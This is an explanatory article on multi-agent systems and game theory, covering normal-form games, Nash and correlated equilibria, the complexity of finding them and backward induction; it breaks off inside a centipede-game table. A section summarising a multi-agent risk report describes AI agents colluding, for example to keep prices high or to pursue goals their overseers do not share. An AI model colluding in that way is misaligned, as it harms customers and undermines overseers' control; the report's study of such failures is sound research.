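# Multi-agent systems: cooperation, competition and deception among AI agents, and the game theory used to study them

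## What a multi-agent system is and how a game describes it

A multi-agent system is a group of autonomous decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment, where each agent's result depends on what the others do. The agents are usually computer programs or robots, such as trading programs on an exchange, driverless cars on the same road, or robots that fetch goods in a warehouse. Each agent observes something of its environment and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. More and more agents now run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a language-model agent as a general-purpose model combined with software scaffolding that lets it act on its surroundings.

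Most of the theory of multi-agent systems comes from game theory, a branch of mathematics used mainly in economics before computer scientists took it up. A game, in this sense, is any situation in which several parties make choices and each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Chess, a price war, and two cars meeting at a narrow bridge are all games.

### Definitions

The field has no agreed definition of a multi-agent system. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, a standard textbook on the theory, decline to define it precisely because the many existing definitions contradict each other and even the word "agent" has no settled meaning. They loosely describe a multi-agent system as multiple autonomous entities with "either diverging information or diverging interests, or both". Their opening example is a program that shops online for its owner. The program has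 to represent the owner's tastes and budget, and what the owner knows about the other programs it will meet, such as rival bidders and shopkeepers' agents.

Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead define a multi-agent system as an environment whose state changes over time and several agents that observe it and act on it to reach their goals. For them, the defining characteristic is that the agents must coordinate their actions with or against each other. The two definitions differ on a version of the book's running example, in which three robots, each steered by a separate agent, collect apples on a grid, and some apples need two or more robots at once. In this version, every agent sees the whole grid and all of them earn the same reward for every apple. Taken strictly, Shoham and Leyton-Brown's definition excludes this team because its agents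 have neither diverging information nor diverging interests. They cannot mean it very strictly, since their own book opens with two chapters on shared problems in which no agent has private preferences. Albrecht and colleagues have a practical reason to include such teams. Each robot has six possible moves, so a single controller for all three would have to choose among 6³ = 216 combinations at every step, while three separate agents choose among six each but then have to coordinate.

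In the *Multiagent Framework* section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth assume that agents act autonomously, each with its own information about the world and the other agents; that the outcome depends on what all of them do; and that each agent tries to maximise its own measure of how good the outcome is. They also define what counts as acting strategically, which the other two textbooks leave vague. An agent acts strategically if it decides what to do based on its goals. Anything that doesn't is part of "nature", a special agent that has no preferences and may act at random. For example, a traffic light on a fixed timer is part of nature, while a car that plans its route around other cars acts strategically.

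A company may have one copy of a language model plan a piece of software, another write it and a third check it, and call the result a multi-agent system. Each copy sees different text, and that difference in information is enough to meet Shoham and Leyton-Brown's loose definition. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) discusses the criticism that many such products are better described as distributed applications of a language model. They fall short of older criteria, which require an agent to control its own actions without outside intervention and to be able to interact with other agents through some common language. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) makes a related complaint, that developers optimise each system in isolation and neglect negotiation, coordination and shared norms. Neither objection has much force when agents with different owners meet in a market, because their interests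 diverge whatever their internal design.

The field grew out of distributed artificial intelligence, which emerged in the 1970s. Much of that work split one problem among several programs that served the same goal, then combined their partial solutions. Multi-agent researchers still divided the work but stopped assuming a common goal, so agents could come from different owners with their own aims. A designer who controls every agent can write each one to fit the rest. When the agents have separate owners, nobody can do that, so designers have to work out what each owner's agent will do independently.

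Agent-based modelling is a related field that is easily confused with multi-agent systems research. Its practitioners simulate many agents that follow simple rules, and need not be intelligent, to explain patterns in nature or society, while multi-agent researchers more often want to solve engineering problems. According to *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), classical agent-based models aimed to capture how individual behaviour generates large-scale patterns, and often simplified the agents' thinking to do so. The distinction between the fields has become less clear now that social scientists use language models to control their simulated people.

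### Preferences and utility

Describing a situation as a game requires a number for how much each agent values each outcome, called the agent's utility or payoff. Game theorists usually assume that agents are self-interested in a specific sense. Shoham and Leyton-Brown explain that a self-interested agent has its own description of which states of the world it likes and acts to bring them about. Those states can include good things happening to others.

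Representing everything an agent cares about with a single number needs justification, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the usual one in 1944. They began with preferences, including preferences between lotteries (random draws among outcomes with known probabilities), and imposed a handful of conditions on them. One condition is that the agent can compare any two outcomes, ties allowed. Another is transitivity, which means that if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C. An agent that violates transitivity is open to a "money pump", in which it pays to swap one item for a second, then for a third, and then for the one it started with, and can repeat the cycle until its money is gone.

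Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, its choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p.

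The scale of an agent's utilities is arbitrary. Multiplying them all by a positive number, or adding a constant to them all, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so one agent's utility can't in general be compared with another's or added to it. Utility also differs from money. Most people would rather have 999,999 dollars for certain than an even chance of two million or nothing, although the gamble pays slightly more on average.

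An agent on its own can then choose by arithmetic. Shoham and Leyton-Brown imagine Alice, who values an evening at the club at 100 and an evening at the cinema or at home at 50. Her enemy Bob spends 60 per cent of his evenings at the club and the rest at the cinema. Her friend Carol spends 25 per cent of hers at the club and the rest at the cinema. Bob's presence lowers the value of the club to Alice by 90 or that of the cinema by 40, and Carol's multiplies whatever is left by 1.5. On average the club is then worth 51.75 to Alice, home 50 and the cinema 46.75, so she goes to the club. Bob and Carol count as nature in Poole and Mackworth's sense, because they go to each place at fixed rates whatever Alice does. But if Bob also wants to avoid Alice, where he goes depends on where he expects her to go, which depends on where she expects him to go, so Alice can no longer use a fixed 60 per cent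 in her calculation.

### The normal form

The simplest way to write down a situation of this kind is the normal-form game. It is a tuple (N, A, u), in which:

- N is a finite set of n players;
- A = A₁ × … × Aₙ, where Aᵢ is the finite set of actions open to player i. An element a = (a₁, …, aₙ) of A, known as an action profile, records one choice by every player;
- u = (u₁, …, uₙ), where uᵢ gives player i's payoff for every action profile.

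Albrecht and colleagues give the same definition in machine learning terms, with "reward" for payoff, "policy" for strategy and "joint action" for action profile. The players choose at the same time, and then the game ends.

Shoham and Leyton-Brown's first example concerns internet congestion. TCP, the protocol that governs internet traffic, has a backoff mechanism that slows senders when they cause congestion, until the congestion subsides. A user could instead run a defective implementation that never backs off. Suppose each of two users runs either the correct version (C) or the defective one (D). If both run C, each has an average delay of 1 millisecond. If both run D, the delay is 3 milliseconds because of extra overhead at the router. If one runs D and the other runs C, the D user has no delay and the C user waits 4 milliseconds. Payoffs are delays with a minus sign, and user 1's payoff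 comes first in each cell.

| | User 2 runs C | User 2 runs D |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 runs C | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| User 1 runs D | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

So N = {1, 2}, both action sets are {C, D}, and the eight numbers in the table give the payoff functions. The table grows quickly as users are added. With ten users and the same two options, it would have 1,024 cells with ten numbers in each.

User 1 does better with D in both columns of the table. If user 2 runs C, D gives user 1 a payoff of 0 and C gives −1. If user 2 runs D, D gives −3 and C gives −4. D therefore strictly dominates C. In symbols, strategy sᵢ strictly dominates sᵢ′ if uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) for every s₋ᵢ, where s₋ᵢ is the strategies of everyone except i. The table is symmetric, so the same holds for user 2. Whatever the other user does, switching from C to D shortens a user's own delay by 1 millisecond and lengthens the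 other user's by 3.

A strategy can be pure, which means a single action, or mixed, which means a choice at random with set probabilities. Player i's expected payoff from a profile of mixed strategies is the average over all the cells, each weighted by the probability that play ends there:

uᵢ(s) = Σₐ uᵢ(a) · s₁(a₁) · … · sₙ(aₙ)

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given the other players' strategies. Suppose user 2 runs C with probability q. User 1's expected payoff is then −q − 4(1 − q) = 3q − 4 from C and −3(1 − q) = 3q − 3 from D. D gives 1 more than C for every q, so it is the best response to anything user 2 might do. Shoham and Leyton-Brown point out that such dominant strategies are rare in games that nobody designed, and in most games the best response depends on what the others choose.

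Because of this dependence, game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player would gain by changing its own strategy alone. In the congestion game, only the four cells need checking, because strict dominance rules out mixed strategies. At (C, C), either user can gain by moving to D. At (C, D), user 1 can cut its delay from 4 milliseconds to 3 by moving to D, and at (D, C), user 2 can do the same. The only Nash equilibrium is (D, D), where neither user can gain by moving alone.

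An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. To judge outcomes without comparing one player's utility with another's, economists use a deliberately weak standard. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none, and an outcome is Pareto optimal if nothing Pareto-dominates it. The game's only equilibrium, (D, D), is not Pareto optimal, because both users prefer (C, C). The other three cells are all Pareto optimal, even the lopsided ones, because any move away from (C, D) makes user 2 worse off and any move away from (D, C) makes user 1 worse off.

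The congestion game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, whose original story has two suspects in separate rooms deciding whether to confess. In the prisoner's dilemma, C and D stand for "cooperate" and "defect". Any payoffs with c > a > d > b give the same dilemma, where a is the payoff when both cooperate, d when both defect, c for defecting against a cooperator and b for cooperating against a defector. The dilemma therefore remains if −4 becomes −5 or if every number goes up by 100. It also remains if the users can talk beforehand, provided they play only once and are rational in the theory's sense. Repeated play with no known end can change the result, which is covered in the section on cooperation between self-interested agents.

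### Three kinds of incentive

Game theorists sort games by how the players' payoffs relate to one another. In a common-payoff game, each outcome gives every player the same payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's example is two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The drivers have no conflict of interest, but they can still crash because (Left, Left) and (Right, Right) are both Nash equilibria, both Pareto optimal, and have the same payoffs.

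A zero-sum game is the opposite extreme. The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In matching pennies, the loser in every cell would rather have shown the other side, so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. In equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time; the section on equilibrium covers how to find such mixtures. Every outcome is Pareto optimal because neither player can gain without the other losing. Albrecht and colleagues define zero-sum games for any number of agents, but Shoham and Leyton-Brown limit them to two because the label loses its meaning with more. Any game becomes zero-sum if one adds a dummy player who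 does nothing and receives whatever payoff makes the total zero.

Most real interactions lie between the extremes. Poole and Mackworth give the example of two neighbouring shops that both want a clean street but compete for the same customers. Interactions like this are called mixed-motive games. Machine-learning researchers tend to use the wider term "general-sum games", which puts no restriction on payoffs. In a textbook example, a wife and husband choose between two films. They would much rather go together than apart, but the wife (who chooses the row) prefers film A and the husband prefers film B.

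| | Film A | Film B |
|---|---|---|
| Film A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Film B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

The congestion game is also mixed-motive, but its conflict differs from that of the couple, who agree that they should meet but disagree about where. The two internet users agree that (C, C) is better than (D, D), but each still does better by running D. Games like this, in which every player gains by not cooperating even though all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

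### Three kinds of failure

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use these classes to sort the ways groups of AI agents can go wrong. They also consider whether the people affected want the agents to cooperate at all, which the tuple (N, A, u) leaves out.

| Failure | Agents' incentives | Is cooperation wanted? | Example |
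|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | Yes | Drivers trained on different road rules |
| Conflict | Mixed | Yes | Both internet users run D |
| Collusion | Usually mixed, sometimes shared | No | Rival sellers keep prices high |

The table has no separate row for zero-sum incentives. When one agent can gain only at the other's expense, cooperation can't make both better off, so its absence isn't a failure.

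In the drivers' table, miscoordination is the outcome in which the cars crash. Hammond and colleagues produced miscoordination between two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They trained one on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle through, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the experimenters built in the conflict, the result shows how badly incompatible conventions can disrupt coordination, but it doesn't indicate how often agents will have such conventions.

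The report defines conflict broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is not Pareto optimal. This includes wars, lawsuits and (D, D) in the congestion game. A low-stakes example is an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant does this, nobody can get a table, even though each assistant is doing what its user wants. Hammond and colleagues conclude that making each agent faithful to its own user will not prevent conflict among users whose interests diverge. The congestion table supports this conclusion, because two perfectly faithful agents, each running D to cut its owner's delay, end up at (D, D).

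In collusion, cooperation is the undesirable outcome. Two petrol stations that compete on price are in much the same position as the internet users, since each gains by undercutting the other and both earn more if neither does. Mutual restraint is their (C, C). But their customers, who do not appear in the table, pay higher prices as a result, and the law in most countries is meant to make the stations defect. The report's main example comes from Germany, where margins at petrol stations rose after many of them adopted pricing algorithms. Agents with fully shared interests can also collude, if they pursue a goal their overseers do not share.

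Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about each other, but warn that conflict and collusion may get worse. The tables support this distinction. In the drivers' game, an agent that predicts the other driver better earns more by doing what both drivers want. In a single round of the congestion game, a more capable agent only chooses D more reliably.

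### What the description takes for granted

A normal-form game makes several assumptions. Every player knows the actions and payoffs of all the players. Albrecht and colleagues describe this as the standard assumption in game theory, whereas the learning agents in their own field usually start without knowing even their own reward function. The players and their actions are fixed, so nobody can join, leave or think of a move that is not in the table. Each player's preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them. The players also decide separately, so user 1 can compare C with D while holding user 2's choice fixed. Hammond and colleagues note that two agents running on the same model might not reason this way. If the other agent will probably choose whatever this one chooses, the agent should compare (C, C) with (D, D), and C is the better choice.

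## Equilibrium: how it is found and what it predicts

Checking four cells was enough to find the equilibrium of the congestion game, but the same check finds none in matching pennies, where the only equilibrium is a pair of mixed strategies. John Nash proved in the early 1950s that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. His theorem doesn't supply a fast way to find an equilibrium, and computer scientists now have strong evidence that no fast method exists for games in general. This matters for prediction because agents that can't find an equilibrium may not play one.

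### Why an equilibrium always exists

The proof that Shoham and Leyton-Brown present, which follows Nash's own of 1951, starts from any profile of mixed strategies s and a rule for adjusting it. For each action a of player i, the rule measures how much the player would gain by switching to that action:

φᵢ(a) = max{0, uᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s)}

It then shifts probability towards the actions with a gain:

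sᵢ′(a) = (sᵢ(a) + φᵢ(a)) / (1 + Σ_b φᵢ(b))

Suppose both players in matching pennies show heads. Player 1 wins and would gain nothing by switching. Player 2 gets −1 and would get 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2, so the rule raises player 2's probability of tails from 0 to (0 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

The rule is continuous, meaning that a small change in s makes only a small change in s′. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps the set of all mixed-strategy profiles into itself must leave at least one profile unchanged. That profile is a Nash equilibrium. Each player plays, with positive probability, at least one action that earns no more than the player's average, so that action has a gain of zero. If any of the player's other actions had a positive gain, the denominator would exceed 1 and the first action would lose probability, which would change the profile. Since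 the profile doesn't change, no action offers any player a gain.

### Calculating a mixed equilibrium

Battle of the Sexes, the game in which a couple chooses between two films, has two pure equilibria: both go to film A, or both go to film B. It also has a mixed equilibrium, which we can find using the fact that a player will randomise between two actions only if both give the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one.

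Suppose the husband chooses film A with probability p. The wife then expects 2p from film A and 1 − p from film B, and these are equal when p = 1/3. So the husband goes to his favourite, film B, with probability 2/3. By the same calculation, the wife goes to her favourite, film A, with probability 2/3. They choose the same film only 4/9 of the time, and each expects 2 × 2/9 + 1 × 2/9 = 2/3. Both would prefer either pure equilibrium, where even the spouse who sees their less preferred film gets 1.

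Strangely, each player's probabilities in this equilibrium depend on the other's payoffs. If the wife valued film A at 3 instead of 2, her own probabilities would stay the same, and her husband would go to film A less often. The equilibrium strategy is also a poor choice for a cautious player. It gives the wife an expected payoff of only 1/3 if her husband always goes to film B. If she chose film A with probability 1/3 instead, her expected payoff would be 2/3 whatever he did.

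Game theorists disagree about what a mixed strategy describes. It could describe a player randomising deliberately, as a footballer taking a penalty might do to keep the goalkeeper guessing. Shoham and Leyton-Brown also suggest that the probabilities could represent the other players' uncertainty about a choice that isn't random, or the share of a large population that takes each action. Deliberate randomising is more plausible for software than for people, since a program can call a random number generator.

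### Zero-sum games

John von Neumann had solved the two-player zero-sum case in 1928. A player's maxmin strategy is the one with the highest worst-case expected payoff, and that payoff is the player's maxmin value. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 1's maxmin value equals the lowest expected payoff to which player 2 can limit player 1. This number is the value of the game, and it is player 1's expected payoff in every equilibrium.

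Either player can therefore find an equilibrium strategy with a linear program, which is a problem of making a linear expression as small or as large as possible under linear constraints. Player 2 chooses a probability yₖ for each of its actions k, and a number v, so as to:

- minimise v
- subject to Σₖ u₁(j, k) · yₖ ≤ v for every action j of player 1
- with Σₖ yₖ = 1 and every yₖ ≥ 0.

The first constraint caps player 1's expected payoff from each action at v, and the program minimizes v. Suppose that in matching pennies, a match on heads pays player 1 three units instead of one, at player 2's expense. If player 2 shows heads with probability y, the constraints are 4y − 1 ≤ v and 1 − 2y ≤ v. The lowest v that satisfies both is 1/3, at y = 1/3. Player 2 should therefore show heads a third of the time, which limits its average loss to 1/3.

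Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An agent in such a game also doesn't have to predict its opponent, because its equilibrium strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game against anyone. These advantages don't carry over to teams. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that a game of two against two is already as hard as the general problem, even when every payoff is a sum of interactions between pairs of players.

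### Why other games are harder

Outside zero-sum games, player 2 isn't trying to minimise player 1's payoff, so a linear program of this kind no longer finds an equilibrium. The standard way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete, but this doesn't suit finding an equilibrium, because an NP-complete problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always does.

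The class that does fit is PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument, directed version". Its defining problem can be pictured as a collection of one-way paths made of stepping stones. Each stone has at most one stone before it and at most one after it, and a short program computes which they are. You start on a stone with none before it. Your path must end somewhere, so another end exists, and the task is to find any end other than the one you started on. The collection may have 2ⁿ stones for a program of size n, so walking the path could take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works.

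Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and Chen and Deng extended the result to two players. This means that the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, and that a fast method for it would solve every other problem in the class quickly too. The result also holds for some approximate equilibria. As *Pure-Circuit* (2022) recounts, the first proof covered approximations with an exponentially small error, and Chen, Deng and Teng then extended it to errors that shrink only polynomially with the size of the game. Most researchers believe that some problems in PPAD have no polynomial-time solution, in which case finding a Nash equilibrium has none either, but nobody has proved this.

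The Lemke–Howson algorithm, the best-known method for two players, follows a path of this sort. It labels each strategy with the player's own actions that the strategy never uses and the opponent's actions that are best responses to it. A pair of strategies is an equilibrium if their labels together include every action of both players, because every action is then either unused or a best response. The algorithm starts at an artificial point where neither player uses any action, so all the labels are present. It drops one label, then changes the two players' strategies in turn until that label reappears.

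For the couple, suppose the algorithm gives up the label for the wife's film A, which moves her to film A. Film A is now the husband's best response, so his label for film A appears twice, once as unused and once as a best response. The algorithm removes the duplicate by moving him to film A. This makes film A the wife's best response, which restores the missing label, and the algorithm stops with both at film A. But in some games, every path it could take is exponentially long. It can also miss equilibria, and there is no efficient way to check whether it has found them all.

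Another method is to guess which actions each player uses with positive probability, known as the player's support. Linear constraints are enough to test a guess. All the actions in a player's support must give the same expected payoff, and no action outside it may give a higher one. The difficulty is the number of guesses. If two players have ten actions each, each has 1,023 possible supports, which makes over a million pairs. Shoham and Leyton-Brown describe a search that tries small supports of similar size first and discards actions that are dominated given the guess. It still takes exponential time in the worst case.

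### Correlated equilibrium

The couple can do much better than 2/3 if they flip a coin that both can see, and go to film A on heads and film B on tails. Each then expects ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since that would mean sitting alone at the other film. This is a correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In general, a random device recommends an action to each player, sometimes privately, and each player does best to follow the recommendation if the others do.

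Every Nash equilibrium corresponds to a correlated equilibrium in which the recommendations are independent. The wider concept is easier to compute. Let p(a) be the probability that the device recommends action profile a. The unknowns p(a) must satisfy:

- Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0 for every player i and every pair of actions aᵢ and aᵢ′, where the sum runs over all a₋ᵢ
- Σₐ p(a) = 1 and every p(a) ≥ 0.

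The first condition means that a player told to play aᵢ can't gain by playing aᵢ′ instead. When the wife is told to go to film A, it requires 2p(A, A) ≥ p(A, B). The coin flip satisfies this, with 1 ≥ 0. The couple's mixed Nash equilibrium satisfies it with equality, since p(A, A) is 2/9 and p(A, B) is 4/9.

The payoffs are known numbers, so every condition for a correlated equilibrium is linear in the unknown probabilities p(a), and a linear program can also find the correlated equilibrium with, say, the highest total payoff. In a Nash equilibrium the players must also randomise independently, so each p(a) must be a product of the players' separate probabilities, and products of unknowns aren't linear.

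The program grows with the payoff table, and a game with many moves can have a short description but an enormous table. In *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a correlated equilibrium of a game described as a tree of moves is no harder than the PPAD problems. They also proved that it is as hard as those problems if the device may choose among only a limited number of action profiles. Whether it is that hard without the limit remains open. They used the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra to explore and derive their results.

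### Settling for an approximation

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a simple method guarantees an ε of 1/2 for two players. It starts with any action A for player 1, then finds player 2's best response B to A, and player 1's best response C to B. Player 2 always plays B, while player 1 plays A and C with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 can't improve on C, and replacing A would gain it at most 1, so its average gain from changing strategy is at most 1/2. Player 2's average gain is also at most 1/2, because B is already its best response to A and another action would gain it at most 1 against C.

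Researchers lowered this figure to 0.3393 in 2008, and it stayed there for fifteen years until a refinement brought it to 1/3. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) lowered it to about 0.3095 with an algorithm that OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and proved correct. For games that look the same to both players, *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Jaillet and Farina, 2026) reached about 0.293 by solving a series of zero-sum games. These worst-case guarantees are weak, because an agent that could still gain 30 per cent of the payoff range has a strong reason to change its strategy.

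For any fixed ε, a method from 2003 finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each in time of roughly n to the power log n, which is slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for ε below some constant this is about the best possible, if finding the end of a PPAD path takes close to exponential time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, proved with help from GPT-6 Astra that, under the same assumption, for every ε below 1 no polynomial-time method can find an ε-Nash equilibrium once there are enough players. Every strategy profile is a 1-Nash equilibrium, so under this assumption no polynomial-time method can give a useful guarantee for every number of players.

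Both results depend on an unproved assumption, and a closely related one is now in doubt. In October 2026, preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude reported algorithms that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, the corresponding assumption about NP-complete problems. Deng and colleagues point out that these algorithms save too little time to contradict the PPAD version of the hypothesis. Another OpenAI preprint reports a proof of a conjecture that would strengthen the case for hardness. Together with earlier work, the conjecture implies that finding strategies that nearly satisfy just most of the players is PPAD-hard, even when each player has two actions and interacts with only three others.

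An approximate equilibrium can also be far from any exact one. In this example from Shoham and Leyton-Brown, ε is a tiny positive number.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| D | 1 + ε/2, 1 | 500, 500 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (D, R), which gives each player 500. But (U, L) is an ε-Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would gain only ε/2 by moving to D. If player 1 did move, player 2 would then move to R and both would get 500.

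### Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, finding one doesn't settle what to do. If the wife acts on the equilibrium at film A and the husband on the one at film B, both get nothing. (This can't happen in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium strategy of one player fits any equilibrium strategy of the other.)

The stag hunt is the standard example. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while either can catch a hare alone. Two companies' agents face the same choice if a new data format is worth adopting only when both switch.

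| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

(Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both equilibria. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for choosing between them. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that is better for everyone, here (Stag, Stag). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is safer when players are unsure what the other will do. A hunter who expects the other to hunt stag with probability q gets 4q on average from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is the better choice only if q is above 3/4. The formal test for risk dominance multiplies the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to switch, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for (Stag, Stag) and 3 × 3 = 9 for (Hare, Hare), so (Hare, Hare) is risk-dominant. If a hare were worth only 1, the threshold would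 drop to 1/4 and (Stag, Stag) would meet both criteria.

Neither criterion helps the couple, because neither film is better for both of them and the products of losses are equal, at 2 × 1 and 1 × 2. Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out for reasons the payoffs don't capture. He asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. Focal points work only if the players share the background that makes an option stand out, and the two copies of GPT-3.5 trained on different countries' road rules didn't share it. In large groups, a convention can also coordinate people's choices, as the section on large populations explains.

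### Does equilibrium predict what agents do?

Computer scientist Kamal Jain summarized the computational objection: "If your laptop cannot find it, neither can the market." If no efficient method finds an equilibrium, there is little reason to expect agents with limited computing power to play one.

The objection is strongest for large games. PPAD-completeness concerns the worst case, and a small game like the stag hunt is easy to solve by hand. Agents that must discover the payoffs by trial face another obstacle. *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds* (2018) proves that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player can require looking up close to N² payoffs, nearly the whole table. A looser form of correlated equilibrium, in which players decide whether to follow the device before they hear its recommendation, takes only about N lookups.

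Even getting close to an equilibrium can be hard, as the results on approximation show, which weakens the general defence some give of equilibrium, that agents need only get close. Particular games may still be much easier than the worst case. The difficulty also arises if agents adjust to one another by trial and error instead of computing an equilibrium. If a simple learning process always reached an equilibrium quickly, a computer could find equilibria quickly by running it. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, conjecture that any process that always reaches Nash equilibrium in games without ties and similar coincidences, and whose individual steps are easy to compute, would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in PPAD. They confirmed this for three families of processes. The section on learning covers rules that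 do reach equilibria in particular kinds of game.

Players with unlimited computing power might not reach an equilibrium either. Suppose the wife and husband are perfectly rational, and each knows that the other is. The wife can reasonably go to film A if she expects her husband there, and he can reasonably go to film B if he expects her there. Game theorists call both choices rationalizable, meaning that a rational player could justify them by beliefs consistent with everyone's rationality, but the couple end up at different films. An equilibrium also requires the players' expectations to be correct, which rationality alone doesn't guarantee.

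Equilibrium is most defensible as a test of stability. Checking a proposed equilibrium is easy, although finding one is hard. The check is to compute each player's payoff from every available action, holding the others' strategies fixed, and see whether any player could gain by switching. If the behaviour a designer wants from a group of agents fails this test, some agent could gain by deviating, and a capable agent will probably notice. This warning is useful even if the designer can't predict what the agents will do instead. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it covers only changes by one agent at a time. In the congestion game, (D, D) passes, but two users who could make a binding agreement would both switch away from it.

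## Games that unfold over time or hide information

A payoff table doesn't show the order of moves. Each player picks a complete strategy before play begins, so the table doesn't distinguish a threat that a player would carry out from one it would drop when the time came. Game theorists draw the game as a tree to show the order of play and what each player knows at each point.

### Trees and backward induction

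A game in extensive form is a tree of decision points, or nodes. At each node one player chooses an action, each action leads to another node or to an end point, and each end point has a payoff for every player. A pure strategy specifies an action for each of a player's nodes, including those that the player's own earlier choices rule out.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market that has one established seller. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war or share the market. The entrant's payoff is listed first.

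| | Fight if the other enters | Share if the other enters |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | −1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Stay out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

(Enter, Share) and (Stay out, Fight) are both Nash equilibria. In the second, the threat of a price war keeps the entrant out, and the incumbent loses nothing by making it because it never has to fight. But the threat is empty, because if the entrant came in anyway, the incumbent would get 0 from fighting and 1 from sharing.

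Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium, from 1965, excludes such threats. A subgame is a node and everything that can follow it, and in a subgame-perfect equilibrium the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. After entry the only decision left is the incumbent's, and its best choice is to share, so (Enter, Share) is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The incumbent could still make its threat credible by committing to it beforehand, for example by giving control of its prices to a program that it can't alter. That adds a move at the start of the tree and makes it a different game.

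Backward induction is the usual way to find a subgame-perfect equilibrium. It starts with the last decisions, works out what each player would choose there, and assigns the resulting payoffs to those nodes. It then moves back one step at a time, repeating this until it reaches the start. Its running time is proportional to the size of the tree, so the hardness results for general games don't apply when every player sees every move. Players in such games also don't need to randomise, because backward induction always finds an equilibrium in pure strategies.

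The practical obstacle is the size of the tree. Shoham and Leyton-Brown put chess at around 10¹⁵⁰ nodes, so chess programs stop at some depth and estimate how good the position is. Many also skip branches that can't affect the result, a technique called alpha-beta pruning. For example, if player 1 already has a move worth 8, and one reply to a second move would hold player 1 to 6, the program can skip the remaining replies to the second move. When the program examines the best moves first, pruning reduces the number of nodes it examines from about bᵐ to about the square root of that, where b is the number of actions at each node and m is the depth.

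### The centipede game

The best-known objection to backward induction comes from the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. On each turn, a player either takes most of a growing pot, which ends the game, or passes to the other player. Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour in the Centipede Game*, ran a six-step version in which the pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 at each step, and whoever takes gets three quarters of it.

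| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A | B | A | B | A | B |
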